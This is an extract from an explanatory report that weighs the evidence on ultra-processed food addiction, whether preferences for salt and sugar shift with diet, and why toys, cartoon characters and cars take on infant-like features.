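In 2023 and 2024, 40 clinicians, researchers and other specialists from ten countries tried to agree on a definition. Unwin, Wiss and Soto-Mota (2025) report in *Ultra-processed food addiction* that the participants agreed on the name "ultra-processed food use disorder" and regarded the condition as primarily a substance use disorder. Thirty-seven of the 40 accepted the final statement, which uses the name "ultra-processed food addiction". But the organizers had recruited people with experience of food addiction, some of them through one another's contacts. The result therefore shows that specialists in the field largely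 agree, but is only weak evidence that they are right.

Supporters also argue that psychiatry has accepted other conditions on weaker evidence. Clinicians can use DSM-5 to diagnose a disorder of nitrous oxide use, despite little research on whether the gas is addictive. DSM-5 also lists caffeine use disorder as a condition that needs further study, based on nine studies of small clinical samples. The caffeine comparison supports adding food addiction to the same list, a modest step because the list is for proposals that are not yet official diagnoses. This would encourage research without telling patients that they have an established disorder.

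### The missing ingredient

Tobacco contains nicotine and alcoholic drinks contain ethanol, but nobody has found a comparable substance in food. Qubit's *Az ultrafeldolgozott élelmiszerek fogyasztása ugyanolyan függőséget okozhat, mint a dohányzás* (2026) quotes Martin Warren, scientific director of the Quadram Institute, a food research centre. He asks whether ultra-processed foods are addictive in themselves, as drugs are, or exploit learned preferences, conditioning and convenience.

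Gearhardt answers that a chemical alone doesn't make a product addictive, since dose and speed of delivery also matter. She thinks several ingredients may act together, and that researchers have focused too much on single ones. That is possible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because if no particular ingredient is required, researchers need another way to predict which foods are addictive.

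The available food categories don't reliably identify which foods may be addictive. McCausland and colleagues found that, of the foods researchers had linked to signs of addiction, only 72.5% were ultra-processed and 57.5% were hyper-palatable. Gearhardt also accepts that homemade cookies may be addictive without being ultra-processed, and that meat substitutes are ultra-processed but probably not very addictive.

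### Addicted to food or to eating?

Even if no ingredient in food is addictive, eating itself could be. DSM-5 recognizes gambling disorder, which is an addiction to an activity rather than a substance. In 2014 the psychiatrist Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues proposed the term "eating addiction" for a similar problem with eating.

*Linking drug and food addiction* summarizes their reasoning that addictive drugs act directly on brain receptors while food does not, and that people have to eat to survive and naturally find food rewarding. Another group later based a scale for eating addiction on what people said about their own eating rather than on the criteria for drug dependence. Two of the three specialists who rejected the 2024 consensus statement also thought the disorder was mainly behavioural.

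The survey evidence is hard to explain on a purely behavioural account. People who have lost control of eating in general should have trouble with many foods, but they rarely report trouble with foods such as celery. Hebebrand's supporters can reply that gamblers also prefer some games to others. A food can be very rewarding, and so a likely focus for compulsive eating, without acting as a drug.

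The choice of model affects treatment. On the substance model, patients should give up the foods that cause trouble, much as a smoker gives up cigarettes. On the behavioural model, they should change when, how and why they eat, and might keep eating those foods.

### Is it an eating disorder under another name?

Critics including the Cambridge psychiatrist Paul Fletcher argue that food addiction overlaps heavily with binge eating disorder. Gearhardt replies that food addiction is far more common, affecting 14% of adults, while binge-type eating disorders affect about 1%.

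By those figures, about 140 of every 1,000 adults would meet the food addiction threshold and about ten would have a binge-type disorder. Even if just over half of those ten also met the threshold, roughly 135 of the 140 would have no binge-type disorder.

Gearhardt concludes that existing diagnoses miss many people who need help. Oliveira and colleagues think the questionnaire groups together cravings, guilt and worries about control, which older theories of eating behaviour explain. Both readings fit the figures. The 14% comes from a questionnaire that requires two symptoms and some distress, and people like Anna can meet that threshold without a clinician examining them.

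The scale can also give positive results for people who eat very little. Oliveira and colleagues cite research in which people with anorexia scored positive whether or not they ever binged. They also cite a nationally representative study by Schulte and Gearhardt, in which underweight people reported more symptoms than any other weight group. Someone with anorexia may experience an ordinary meal as a loss of control, so honest answers can produce a positive score. A clinician relying on that score could then tell a starving patient to give up more foods.

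This means a positive score is not enough for a diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the scale is wrong about everyone else. LaFata and colleagues have since developed a structured interview, in which a clinician can ask what a patient means by losing control. Oliveira and colleagues object that the interview keeps the same drug criteria and may count ordinary lapses as symptoms.

### What brain scans have found

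In 2011 Gearhardt and colleagues scanned the brains of young women as they saw a picture signalling a chocolate milkshake and then tasted the milkshake. While expecting it, the 15 women with high food addiction scores had more activity in the caudate, a region involved in motivation, than the 11 with low scores. When they drank it, the high scorers had less activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps the brain judge rewards. Researchers have seen a similar pattern of strong anticipation and a weaker response to the reward in drug addiction.

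Oliveira and colleagues call this kind of evidence circular, because researchers use the questionnaire to decide who counts as addicted, and the scans then appear to validate the questionnaire. This criticism is only partly fair, because the two groups' scans could have looked the same. The difference suggests that the scores reflect something about how people respond to food. But binge eating or strict dieting might produce the same pattern, and 26 women is a small sample.

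A 2001 study in *The Lancet* found that obese people had fewer available dopamine D2 receptors, as people with drug addictions do. Benton and Young later combined 33 studies of a gene variant linked to having fewer of these receptors and found no difference in body mass index between people with and without the variant. Neither result bears directly on food addiction, since about two-thirds of obese people having weight-loss surgery don't meet the threshold for it.

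In 2025 Valerie Darcey, Kevin Hall and colleagues published a more direct test of whether such food triggers a drug-like release of dopamine. They gave 50 healthy young adults of widely varying weight an ultra-processed milkshake high in fat and sugar, and scanned them using PET with a tracer that competes with dopamine for receptors. When dopamine rises, less of the tracer binds. Researchers use the same method to study addictive drugs. On average the milkshake produced no significant change in tracer binding in the striatum (p = 0.62), and people's responses were not significantly related to their body fat.

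This result counts against the claim that such foods release dopamine on the scale of many addictive drugs. It doesn't rule out a smaller rise that the scanner couldn't detect, and responses varied widely between people. The team measured responses after people drank the milkshake, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to the sight or smell of food they craved. A large dopamine rise also isn't a necessary sign of addiction, because some human PET studies have failed to find one after doses of opioids.

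### Rats without constant access to sugar

Much of the evidence that sugar can act like a drug comes from rats. In 1988 Hernandez and Hoebel found that sugar solution raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Later, Nicole Avena, Pedro Rada and Bartley Hoebel took away rats' food for 12 hours a day, then gave them sugar solution and ordinary food for the other 12. The rats learned to drink large amounts as soon as the sugar arrived. When the researchers gave them a drug that blocks opioid receptors, the rats showed signs of withdrawal, such as chattering teeth. Their dopamine also continued to rise each day when they drank the sugar, whereas this response normally fades once a food becomes familiar.

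In a 2016 review, Margaret Westwater, Paul Fletcher and Hisham Ziauddeen concluded that rats show addiction-like behaviour such as bingeing only when their access to sugar is intermittent, not when they can drink it at any time. They also found little evidence of sugar addiction in humans. Supporters of the diagnosis object that the review appeared in a journal supplement whose sponsor had ties to industry. That is a reason to check the review carefully, but it doesn't explain why the feeding schedule mattered so much.

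The rats' schedule resembles strict dieting more than all-day snacking. Oliveira and colleagues ask whether dietary restriction could similarly explain some of the cravings and loss of control that people report. If it does, telling patients to avoid their favourite foods might make their symptoms worse.

### What would settle the dispute

A treatment trial could test that possibility. Researchers could randomly assign people who meet the threshold either to give up ultra-processed food or to learn to eat regular meals with no forbidden foods, as many therapists advise for binge eating. If the first group improved more and binged less, that would support the substance model. If giving up foods led to more bingeing, the dieting explanation would be more plausible. Unwin and colleagues report that most participants in abstinence-based group programmes managed to abstain and felt better, but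 say randomized trials are still needed to compare treatments.

Researchers could also follow people for several years to check whether a high score predicts worse health after accounting for binge eating, dieting and depression. If it doesn't, the new diagnosis would add little to the existing ones. In laboratory experiments, they could vary sugar, fat and speed of digestion independently to see whether any combination makes people keep seeking a food they no longer enjoy. Researchers have found this separation of wanting from liking in rats, and finding it in people would be better evidence of addiction than high ratings for foods such as pizza.

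Lawsuits that accuse companies of selling addictive food may depend on whether food addiction is a real disorder, but other decisions can be made before that is settled. Volunteers in Hall's first feeding trial ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, and measuring that increase didn't require diagnosing them with a disorder. A soft, calorie-dense biscuit can lead people to overeat even if they could easily give it up.

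## Can tastes for salt and sugar be shifted?

A taste panel finds the recipe people like best on the day of the test. How salty they like their food depends partly on what they have been eating, and adults who cut down on salt for a few months come to prefer less salty food. Trials of sugar and sweet food have not found the same change in adults.

### What babies like

Babies like sweetness from birth. Nestle, in *Industry-funded study of the week* (2026), points out that the sugars in breast milk encourage them to suck. But newborns are indifferent to salty water or reject it, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Taste and Flavor Roles of Sodium in Foods* (2010). They begin to prefer it to plain water at about four to six months, perhaps partly because their taste cells have matured.

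Researchers disagree about how much of this liking people learn. *Reducing Sodium in Foods* favours learning as the explanation but calls the evidence inconclusive. Other researchers think a liking for salt evolved because the body needs sodium but can't store much of it, and sodium is hard to find away from the sea. These views are compatible if people inherit a liking for salt and experience sets how much salt they like.

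Food companies did not create the taste for a lot of salt. The Institute of Medicine cites an estimate that people in Britain and France consumed 4,000 to 5,000 mg of sodium a day in 1850, or about 10 to 13 g of salt. English adults ate 8.4 g of salt a day in 2018–19. The 1850 figure is rough because nobody measured sodium in urine then, but people had already been preserving food with salt for thousands of years.

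A baby's diet may have a lasting effect on taste, though the evidence is limited. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned babies to a low-sodium or normal-sodium diet for six months. The low-sodium group had lower blood pressure 15 years later, but the researchers did not measure how much salt either group liked.

### Eating less salt, then liking less

*Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (Bertino, Beauchamp and Engelman, 1982) reports the best-known trial in adults. Young adults kept to a low-sodium diet for five months. The researchers gave them soups and crackers with different amounts of salt during the diet and in the two months before it. The dieters' preferred amount of salt fell in both foods, and crackers began to taste saltier to them. The preferred amount did not fall in a control group whose members ate as much salt as they wanted.

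The trial is stronger evidence that preferences can change than it is for any particular size of change. The Institute of Medicine says the trial had "a very small number" of participants, whose preferences took two to three months to change. The Institute reports a 30 to 50% cut in sodium, while a later review, *The Influence of Taste Liking*, gives 24% for what appears to be the same trial.

*Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (1986) reports a year-long trial in which adults on a low-sodium diet added salt to cream soup until they liked it. They brought it to 0.72% salt at the start and 0.33% by week 24. They added similar amounts at weeks 13, 24 and 52, so most of the change had happened within about three months and it lasted as long as the diet did. In another experiment by Bertino's group, people on a higher-salt diet came to like more salt.

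These trials changed people's whole diet, which a soup company can't do. Bobowski, Rendahl and Vickers (2015), in *Preference for salt in a food may be alterable*, tested whether changing one product is enough to shift preference. They gave 83 adults tomato juice for 16 weeks without putting them on a low-sodium diet. One group's juice reached a low-sodium target by week 4, and the other's reached the same target in small steps at week 14. By the end, both groups liked the reduced-salt juices more than before and preferred less salt in tomato juice.

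So people did not need gradual cuts to adjust. But both groups drank reduced-salt juice, so there was no control group for measuring how much scores rise when people get used to a drink. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the result well, because liking for the saltiest juice did not rise. A bigger limitation is that the volunteers had agreed to take part in a study. A shopper who dislikes the new juice in week 4 can buy another brand instead of drinking it until week 16.

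People also seem to make up for missing salt much less than smokers make up for missing nicotine. In *Failure to compensate decreased dietary sodium with increased table salt usage* (1987), 11 students ate all their meals at a research centre for about three months. Researchers roughly halved the sodium in the food, from about 3,100 to 1,600 mg a day, and secretly weighed the students' saltshakers. The students replaced less than a fifth of the missing sodium with table salt. The Institute of Medicine suggests that salt on the surface of food tastes stronger than salt mixed through it, so people need less.

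### Sweeter puddings, same favourite

Paul Wise of the Monell Center, a research institute for taste and smell, and his colleagues ran a similar trial with sugar. They recruited people who usually drank at least two sugary soft drinks a day. For three months, one group replaced 40% of its calories from simple sugars with fat, protein and complex carbohydrate, while the other ate as usual. Each month both groups rated vanilla puddings and raspberry drinks containing different amounts of sugar.

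In *Reduced dietary intake of simple sugars alters perceived sweet taste intensity* (2015), Wise and colleagues report that by the third month, people on a low-sugar diet rated puddings about 40% sweeter than the control group did. Their ratings of pleasantness did not change. According to Nutrition Insight's *Low sugar diet does not change preferred level of sweetness* (2015), the low-sugar group preferred 32.4% sugar in pudding and 13.5% in the drink, while the control group preferred 31.2% and 13.9%. When the diet ended, the low-sugar group quickly went back to eating as much sugar as before.

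This result is puzzling, because if people like a particular sensation of sweetness, and pudding now tastes 40% sweeter, they should want less sugar in it. The dieters may have been comparing the pudding with the blander food they had been eating, and so rated the same sensation higher. Only 13 dieters and 16 controls finished, so the trial could also have missed a modest change in preference. PepsiCo helped to fund the trial and two PepsiCo employees were co-authors, though the company otherwise had no role in the design or analysis.

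*The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Čad, Mars and colleagues, published online in November 2025), a much larger study, reached the same conclusion about liking. It assigned 180 Dutch adults to eat few, some or many sweet foods for six months. Researchers supplied about half of each person's food and counted anything that tasted sweet as a sweet food, whether the sweetness came from sugar, artificial sweetener, fruit or dairy.

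| Group | Sweet items among supplied food | Planned calories from sweet food | Reported calories from sweet food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 10–15% | 14.3% |
| Regular | 35% | 25–30% | 20.7% |
| High | 80% | 40–45% | 27.0% |

Participants rated how much they liked six foods, including lemonade, custard and cake, each at five levels of sweetness. After six months, the groups showed no difference in how their liking, body weight or choice of sweet foods at a breakfast buffet had changed. Once the trial ended, people returned to getting about 20% of their calories from sweet food, though shops still sold everything they had been eating during the trial.

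Nestle objects that the trial's funders included the American Beverage Association and the International Sweeteners Association, which have reason to welcome this result. The researchers registered their analysis plan beforehand and an independent committee oversaw the work, so the funding is a weak reason to doubt the ratings. The small contrast between the diets matters more, because Čad and colleagues put the usual Dutch diet at about 28% of calories from sweet food, and even the "high" group ate no more than that.

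The trial also varied the share of sweet foods in people's diets without changing the recipes. It therefore counts against advice to avoid sweet tastes in general, but doesn't show what would happen if a company gradually reduced the sugar in a biscuit. Čad and colleagues cite two studies in which exposure changed what people liked, but only in drinks or solutions very similar to the ones they had been given. In another, the sweetness people preferred in soft drinks stayed the same over six months.

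### Why salt and sugar may differ

The most obvious explanation, though an incomplete one, is that people are born liking sweetness, which leaves less for experience to decide. Babies are also born disliking bitterness, yet many grow up to enjoy coffee. Evolution may also have favored a lasting taste for sugar, because sugar supplies energy and an animal that lost its taste for energy after a few lean months would have been worse off. None of these trials tested that guess. Beauchamp, who worked on both the 1982 salt trial and Wise's sugar trial, says only that the factors behind the two likings may differ.

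Part of the difference may come from the methods. In the salt trials, people ate less salt for months and researchers often tested them on soup, where a change is easy to taste. Nobody has cut the sugar in a biscuit and the salt in a soup by the same small steps and compared the results. All these trials also involved adults, and eating sweet or salty food in childhood might set preferences that are hard to change later.

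Manufacturers can keep a drink sweet without sugar because many molecules fit the sweet receptor, but no one has found a comparable substitute for salt. The main salt receptor probably admits only sodium and lithium. Lithium is toxic, and potassium chloride, another candidate, tastes bitter to many people. However, people can learn to want less salt, which does not seem to be true of sugar.

### Cuts too small to notice

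A manufacturer can also lower salt without waiting for tastes to change, by making each cut smaller than the *just-noticeable difference*, the smallest change people can reliably detect. The Institute of Medicine puts this difference at about 10% for simple solutions of a taste substance. One researcher thought it might be 20% in real food, but an industry representative reported that people noticed cuts well below 10% in some products. Salt also masks bitterness and makes soup seem thicker, so people may notice that a soup tastes more bitter or seems thinner before they notice that it is less salty.

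If each step removes 5% of the salt that is left, the amount after n steps is

S = S₀ × 0.95ⁿ

Cutting the salt in a loaf by 5% at a time takes it from 1.20 g per 100 g to 1.14, 1.08, 1.03, 0.98, 0.93 and finally 0.88 g. Six steps remove 26.5% of the salt (0.95⁶ is 0.735), and 14 would remove just over half. Each loaf is hard to tell from the one before it, but most people could probably tell the first from the last if they ate them side by side.

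Researchers in Sydney tested gradual salt reduction on volunteers from a hospital's staff. For six weeks, one group ate ordinary bread while another ate bread with about 5% less salt each week, until a quarter of the salt was gone. The second group was no more likely to report a change from week to week and liked the bread just as much. Their ratings of its saltiness did fall, so they tasted some difference even though they did not report it. The Institute of Medicine cites the trial as evidence for gradual cuts.

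Other tests suggest that manufacturers could go further. Medical Xpress' *Bread with 50% less salt is just as appetizing* (2011) describes a Dutch trial in which 116 people chose breakfast from a buffet for four weeks while researchers lowered the salt in some groups' bread each week. FoodNavigator-USA's *Researchers back step-wise sodium reduction for consumer acceptance* (2012) reports that a Minnesota team used trained tasters to plan a 12-step reduction of sodium in broth.

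Six weeks is probably too short for preferences to have shifted much. The Sydney bread may have stayed popular because people like bread about equally across a range of salt levels, and a quarter less salt was still within that range. Deeper cuts would fall outside it, so a manufacturer making them would also need customers' preferences to shift.

### The firm that cuts alone

Suppose a woman gets a tenth of her salt from one brand of soup, and the company cuts the soup's salt by 30%. Her total intake falls by 3%, which is unlikely to change what she likes in other food. But when she tries a rival's soup, she can taste the full difference, and she may switch. The tomato juice trial suggests she would adjust to the new soup if she kept eating it, but the company can't make her do so.

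If every company cuts salt at the same time, a customer has no saltier soup to compare with, and her whole diet changes enough to shift her preference. A company that cuts first risks losing her, while its rivals share any benefit from her changed taste (a later section models this competition). In 2011 Campbell put some sodium back into a line of soups after making large cuts. According to FoodNavigator-USA's *Commercial vegetable soups could have up to 50% less salt* (2012), the company said that 480 mg of sodium per serving had worked well in condensed tomato soup, but that one approach did not suit every soup.

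### What Britain achieved

Britain has tried to get companies to cut salt together by setting shared targets. Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues describe the programme as voluntary, with 108 targets for 2024 covering different kinds of food from shops and restaurants. The government wants adults to eat no more than 6 g of salt a day.

Average salt intake in England fell from 8.8 g a day in 2005–06 to 8.5 g in 2011 and 8.0 g in 2014 (Public Health England, *New PHE data on salt consumption levels*). In the next survey, in 2018–19, it was 8.4 g (Public Health England, *National Diet and Nutrition Survey*). The rise was not statistically significant, but intake had not changed significantly since 2008–09 either (Action on Salt, *National Diet and Nutrition Survey*). A government progress report in 2018 found that food sold in shops had met just over half of the average salt targets for 2017.

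The surveys show that intake remained 40% above the recommended maximum despite the programme, though they can't show what people would have eaten without it. In *Food*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Merron (2026) said that the next urine survey would start in late 2026 and report in 2029, so it will be years before anyone can check whether the 2024 targets lowered intake.

The voluntary sugar programme did worse against its target. In 2016 the government asked companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's intake, such as biscuits, cereals and yogurts. The final report, in 2022, found that sugar had fallen by 3.5% in products from manufacturers and supermarkets. It fell by more than 10% in cereals and yogurts, so the target was harder to meet for some foods than others. Sugar fell by over 40% in soft drinks covered by a separate tax,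 though drink makers had the advantage of being able to use sweeteners.

### When products train the panel

If people come to like the amount of salt they usually eat, a panel's favourite recipe depends on what companies have already been selling. Let b be the level of salt people like best and s the level in the food they eat. A simple model is

new b = b + k(s − b)

where k is the share of the gap that closes in each period. Suppose k is 0.5, and all bread contains 1.2 g of salt per 100 g, which is also what people like best. A panel will tell bakers to keep the recipe. Now suppose every baker cuts to 0.9 g. The best-liked level falls to 1.05 g after one period, 0.975 g after two, and gets closer to 0.9 g after that. A panel at that stage will again tell bakers to keep the recipe they have.

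Both panels accurately report how much they like the product that day, but neither can tell bakers which level would serve customers better in the long run. In the report's notation, r depends on past products, as it does with nicotine, but for salt the dependence seems to reverse within a few months and doesn't require a drug.

The same process could also make people prefer saltier food. If companies always sold bread 5% saltier than people liked best, the preferred level, b, would rise by 2.5% each period in this model, or 28% after ten periods. Companies might do this if people chose stronger recipes when tasting a few mouthfuls than they enjoy over a whole meal. But the estimates for 1850 give little sign of a steady rise, and a company that tests its bread well would normally stop at the level people like best.

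The trials suggest that k is close to zero over six months for sweetness in adults, so a panel's answer should depend much less on which products its members have eaten recently. For salt, a company that wanted to know whether customers could be just as happy with less would have to give panellists the low-salt version for about three months before asking them to rate it.

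## Why do toys, characters and products look like infants?

In 1943 the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain features of babies make adults feel affection and want to look after them, and that a doll or a puppy with the same features has the same effect. Teddy bears, cartoon characters and some cars share several of these features. Their makers may have arrived at these designs partly by making more of whatever sold.

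### Lorenz's list

Lorenz called the features the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009) lists them as a large head, a high and protruding forehead, large eyes, chubby cheeks, a small nose and mouth, short thick limbs and a plump body. Lorenz also mentioned low-set eyes, a springy feel and clumsy movements. He thought the features add together, so that an object with several is more lovable than an object with one.

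A human baby dies without years of care, so adults who felt drawn to babies would have raised more of them. Early humans may also have helped care for children who weren't their own, which would explain why people respond to a stranger's baby.

*Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’* notes that Lorenz worked by eye and measured nothing. Later researchers had to find out which features matter and how much.

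### Changing a baby's face by a few per cent

Many early experiments used simple line drawings. Glocker's team used photographs. They measured 40 babies' faces, scaled so that every head was 500 pixels long, and calculated the average and standard deviation of six measures:

| Measure | Average | Standard deviation | Change that adds baby schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face width | 317.4 pixels | 14.0 | Wider |
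| Forehead length as a share of face length | 130.8% | 10.8 | Higher |
| Eye width as a share of face width | 18.5% | 0.9 | Larger |
| Nose length as a share of head length | 14.8% | 0.9 | Shorter |
| Nose width as a share of face width | 24.3% | 1.6 | Narrower |
| Mouth width as a share of face width | 28.4% | 2.1 | Narrower |

They then used morphing software to make two new versions of 17 of the faces, one with more baby schema and one with less. They scored each face by working out how many standard deviations each of the six measures lay from the average in the babyish direction, then taking the mean. The enhanced faces averaged 1.0, the unaltered ones 0 and the reduced ones −1.1. These changes are small, since moving a measure by one standard deviation changes it by only 4 to 8%.

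The analysis covered 62 students who rated how cute the babies were and 44 others who rated how much they wanted to take care of them, both from 1 to 5. The enhanced faces got the highest cuteness ratings and the reduced faces the lowest, with no significant difference between men and women.

The wish to care followed the same order overall, but the sexes differed. The gap between the enhanced and unaltered faces was 4.7 times its standard error for women and 0.8 times for men, so the men's gap could easily be chance. A cuter face may not always bring a stronger wish to care, though only 19 men took part in that half of the study.

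According to the British Psychological Society, men and women in one experiment pressed a key equally often to keep babies' faces on a screen, and both worked harder for the cuter faces.

In *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009) also showed the baby faces to 16 childless women in a brain scanner. The enhanced faces produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens than the other two versions, which did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers think this activity reflects a motivation to care for the baby. The scans can't confirm that, because the same region responds to sugar and nicotine, and the women only rated pictures.

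Glocker and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the response to infant features evolved and how much people learn. They cite evidence that babies as young as four months show it, but all 16 women in their study had babysat or had a younger sibling, so experience may have shaped their responses.

The researchers kept every measure within two standard deviations of the average so that the faces still looked normal. This means they didn't test supernormal stimuli, such as a doll with eyes larger than any baby's. They also changed all six measures together, so their results can't show which one matters most, unlike Ross-Smith's results for the gull chicks' rod.

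### Mickey Mouse gets younger

In a 1979 essay, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould applied Lorenz's list to Mickey Mouse. The early Mickey was mischievous and sometimes cruel, and he had a pointed snout and small eyes. Over about fifty years, by Gould's measurements, Disney's artists enlarged his eyes from 27% to 42% of the length of his head, and his head from 43% to 48% of the length of his body.

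Gould measured only three drawings of one character, Mickey Mouse. Disney was also making Mickey better behaved in those years, so the artists may have drawn him younger to suit his new personality, regardless of what audiences preferred.

### A museum of teddy bears

Hinde and Barden (1985), in *The Evolution of the Teddy Bear*, reasoned that a similar change in an unrelated character would make Lorenz's explanation more believable. The teddy bear is named after President Theodore Roosevelt, who refused to shoot a captured bear on a hunting trip in Mississippi. A newspaper cartoonist drew the scene, and later printings showed a smaller, cuter bear, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Teddy bear 1903*. Some of the teddy bear's cuteness therefore predates its sale in shops.

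Hinde and Barden measured bears from an exhibition at the Cambridge Folk Museum. The oldest, from 1903, had a low forehead, a long snout and a muzzle. They calculated two ratios for each bear:

forehead ratio = height from eyes to crown ÷ height from eyes to base of head

snout ratio = length from snout tip to back of head ÷ height of head

Later toy bears had higher foreheads and shorter snouts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation with date was 0.52 for forehead height and −0.74 for snout length. Snouts had stopped shrinking by the 1930s.

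They suggest that the types of bear that sell well one year take up more shelf space the next. This resembles the bakeries in the first section, with two complications. Toymakers can guess what buyers like, so new designs are not random. The bears already on sale may also change what buyers want, as salty bread does.

The museum sample contained only 15 bears. In a much larger test, Borredon, Bulamac and colleagues (2025), in *Did Teddy Bears Culturally Evolve to Be Cuter?*, collected pictures of 250 bears that eight European and American firms had made between the 1900s and the 1980s. They registered three predictions in advance, and one of them held:

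| Prediction | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Foreheads get higher | Supported | 0.002 |
| Eyes get larger relative to the head | No significant change | 0.33 |
| Heads get rounder | No significant change | 0.77 for a wider head, 0.29 for a rounder one |

On average, the eyes moved from above the middle of the face to below it. But the correlation between forehead height and date was only 0.25, about half the earlier figure. Borredon and colleagues suspect that the museum chose bears that suited modern taste, and their own sample may have the same problem, since people tend to keep and photograph the bears they like.

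Borredon and colleagues suggest that roundness may have reached its most appealing level early and stayed there, as the amount of sugar in a food does at its bliss point. This explanation is possible, but it would make almost any result fit the theory. Researchers could test it by asking buyers to choose between toy bears that differ only in how round their heads are.

A Pooh bear that Hinde and Barden found in a Cambridge shop fits the trend badly, with a forehead ratio of 0.59, far below the others. Pooh bears had been on sale since the 1920s, so a popular story may make up for a small forehead.

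### Who was choosing?

Morris, Reddy and Bunting (1995), in *The survival of the cutest*, noticed that this account does not easily explain why people mostly buy teddy bears for young children, who need care themselves and have little evolutionary reason to want to give it. When the researchers let children choose between bears with babyish features and bears with adult ones, six- and eight-year-olds preferred the babyish bears, but four-year-olds did not.

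If that result is right, adults and older children probably did most to shape the toy. Suppose four-year-olds would rate a long-snouted bear and a baby-faced bear 7 out of 10 each, while their parents would give the long-snouted bear 5 and the baby-faced bear 8. The parents pay, so the baby-faced bear sells better and the maker produces more of it. The maker can use sales figures to learn what parents like, but can learn almost nothing from them about what the children like.

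But young children do notice the features. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues tested children aged three to six on pictures of people, dogs and cats in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* (2014). The amount of baby schema in a face affected both the children's cuteness ratings and their eye movements. A child can find a face cute and still choose a toy for another reason, such as how soft it is.

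Adults may also have wanted the bears for themselves. Society women were carrying them as accessories by 1906, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Borredon and colleagues add that some early bears may have been collectibles for adults, which may have reduced the pressure to make them cuddly.

A firm that knows it has two audiences can design for both, as Philip Morris did with Lunchables.

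### Baby-faced cars

Car designers talk about the "face" of a car. Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011), in *Isn't It Cute*, tested whether making that face more like a baby's changes how people respond. A graphic designer altered pictures of 16 cars, making the headlights 20% larger and the middle grille 20% smaller. The designer also made the air intake 20% narrower and 20% taller, because babies have small mouths with relatively thick lips.

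Students looked at the original and altered cars while electrodes recorded activity in the cheek muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth. These recordings can detect a smile too slight to see. The 28 students in the analysis rated the altered cars slightly cuter, at 3.75 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.49 for the originals. The cheek muscle was also more active when they looked at the altered cars, starting in the first second.

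Miesler and colleagues interpret this as a rapid and presumably innate response, but their other results make that doubtful. Every student had already rated the same cars for attractiveness, and during those ratings the altered cars produced no more muscle activity than the originals. An automatic response should have appeared then too, although the study may have missed it because only 24 students' recordings were usable.

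The difference was also no longer significant when students saw the cars again in the cuteness round, because the original cars produced more smiling than before. The paper's summary calls the effect stable, but this is true only of the response to the altered cars, which did not fall significantly.

The altered cars scored no higher for attractiveness than the originals (3.61 against 3.66). Cuteness and attractiveness are therefore different targets, and a car company that wants buyers to admire its cars may gain nothing from bigger headlights.

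### Cute can mean playful

Some cute products look nothing like babies. Nenkov and Scott (2014), in *So Cute I Could Eat It Up*, distinguish baby-like cuteness from *whimsical* cuteness, which suggests fun. In one experiment, students at a taste test served themselves ice cream with either a plain scoop or one shaped like a smiling woman. Students with the smiling scoop took about 30% more, according to Dawn's *Different kinds of cuteness*. The two scoops were the same size, and 33 students took part (Alpha Architect (2014)).

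Earlier research had found that people behave more carefully after seeing cute babies or baby animals. Nenkov and Scott conclude that whimsical products instead make people more indulgent. Schnurr (2019) attributes the difference to people associating baby-like cuteness with weakness and vulnerability, and whimsical cuteness with playfulness.

The 30% figure comes from 33 people, so it could be far from the true effect. But it suggests that a firm can change how much people eat without changing the recipe, and a taste panel that rates plain samples would not detect this effect.

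### Does cuteness sell?

A cute design can put buyers off. In an experiment reported on a conference poster, Kim (2017) compared a plain portable battery charger with a cute one. People's intention to buy was 4.57 for the plain charger and 3.5 for the cute one, and their quality ratings were 5.01 and 4.06. Kim's analysis suggests that people thought the maker of the cute charger had put its effort into looks instead of function. Shoppers may not think this about a toy, because looks are a large part of what they are paying for.

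In the United States, conservatives were more likely than liberals to like and buy products with childlike features, according to Kellogg Insight's *Cashing In on Cute*. The researchers, Achar and Keller, attribute this partly to cuteness being associated with values such as innocence and purity.

None of these experiments shows how much babyish features add to a product's sales. A firm could find out by selling two versions that differ only in those features, at the same price, in similar shops. Glocker and colleagues suggest that the baby schema may explain the success of the Volkswagen Beetle, but that success is much weaker evidence than such a test would provide, because the car was also cheap for much of its history.

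### Care, company and pointed teeth

Sherman and Haidt argued in 2011 that cuteness mainly makes people want to interact with a baby, by playing with it or talking to it, and leads to care only indirectly. They pointed out that newborns need the most care, yet adults find babies cutest some months later, when the babies can smile back. Their account explains a smiling ice-cream scoop better than Lorenz's does. It also fits the results for men in Glocker's study, who found the enhanced babies cuter but felt no stronger urge to care for them.

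The psychologist Hiroshi Nittono makes a similar argument about *kawaii*, usually translated from Japanese as "cute". People in Japan also use the word for things like flowers and sweets, which have no baby features and need no care. Western experiments are poor evidence about such cultural differences. Glocker's study used only white babies, and Borredon's used only bears from Europe and the United States.

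The response also varies within a single group. Among 200 childless women, self-reported maternal tendencies predicted how rewarding they found cuter infant faces (Hahn, 2015, *Reported maternal tendencies predict reward value infant facial cuteness*). This supports a link between the response and caregiving, at least for faces of real babies.

Some researchers now apply the baby schema well beyond bodies. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* includes babyish names and computer-generated avatars. This broader definition may be useful for studying what people associate with infants, but people did not evolve a response to the sound of a particular name. As researchers include more such cues, Lorenz's evolutionary explanation becomes less able to account for all of them.

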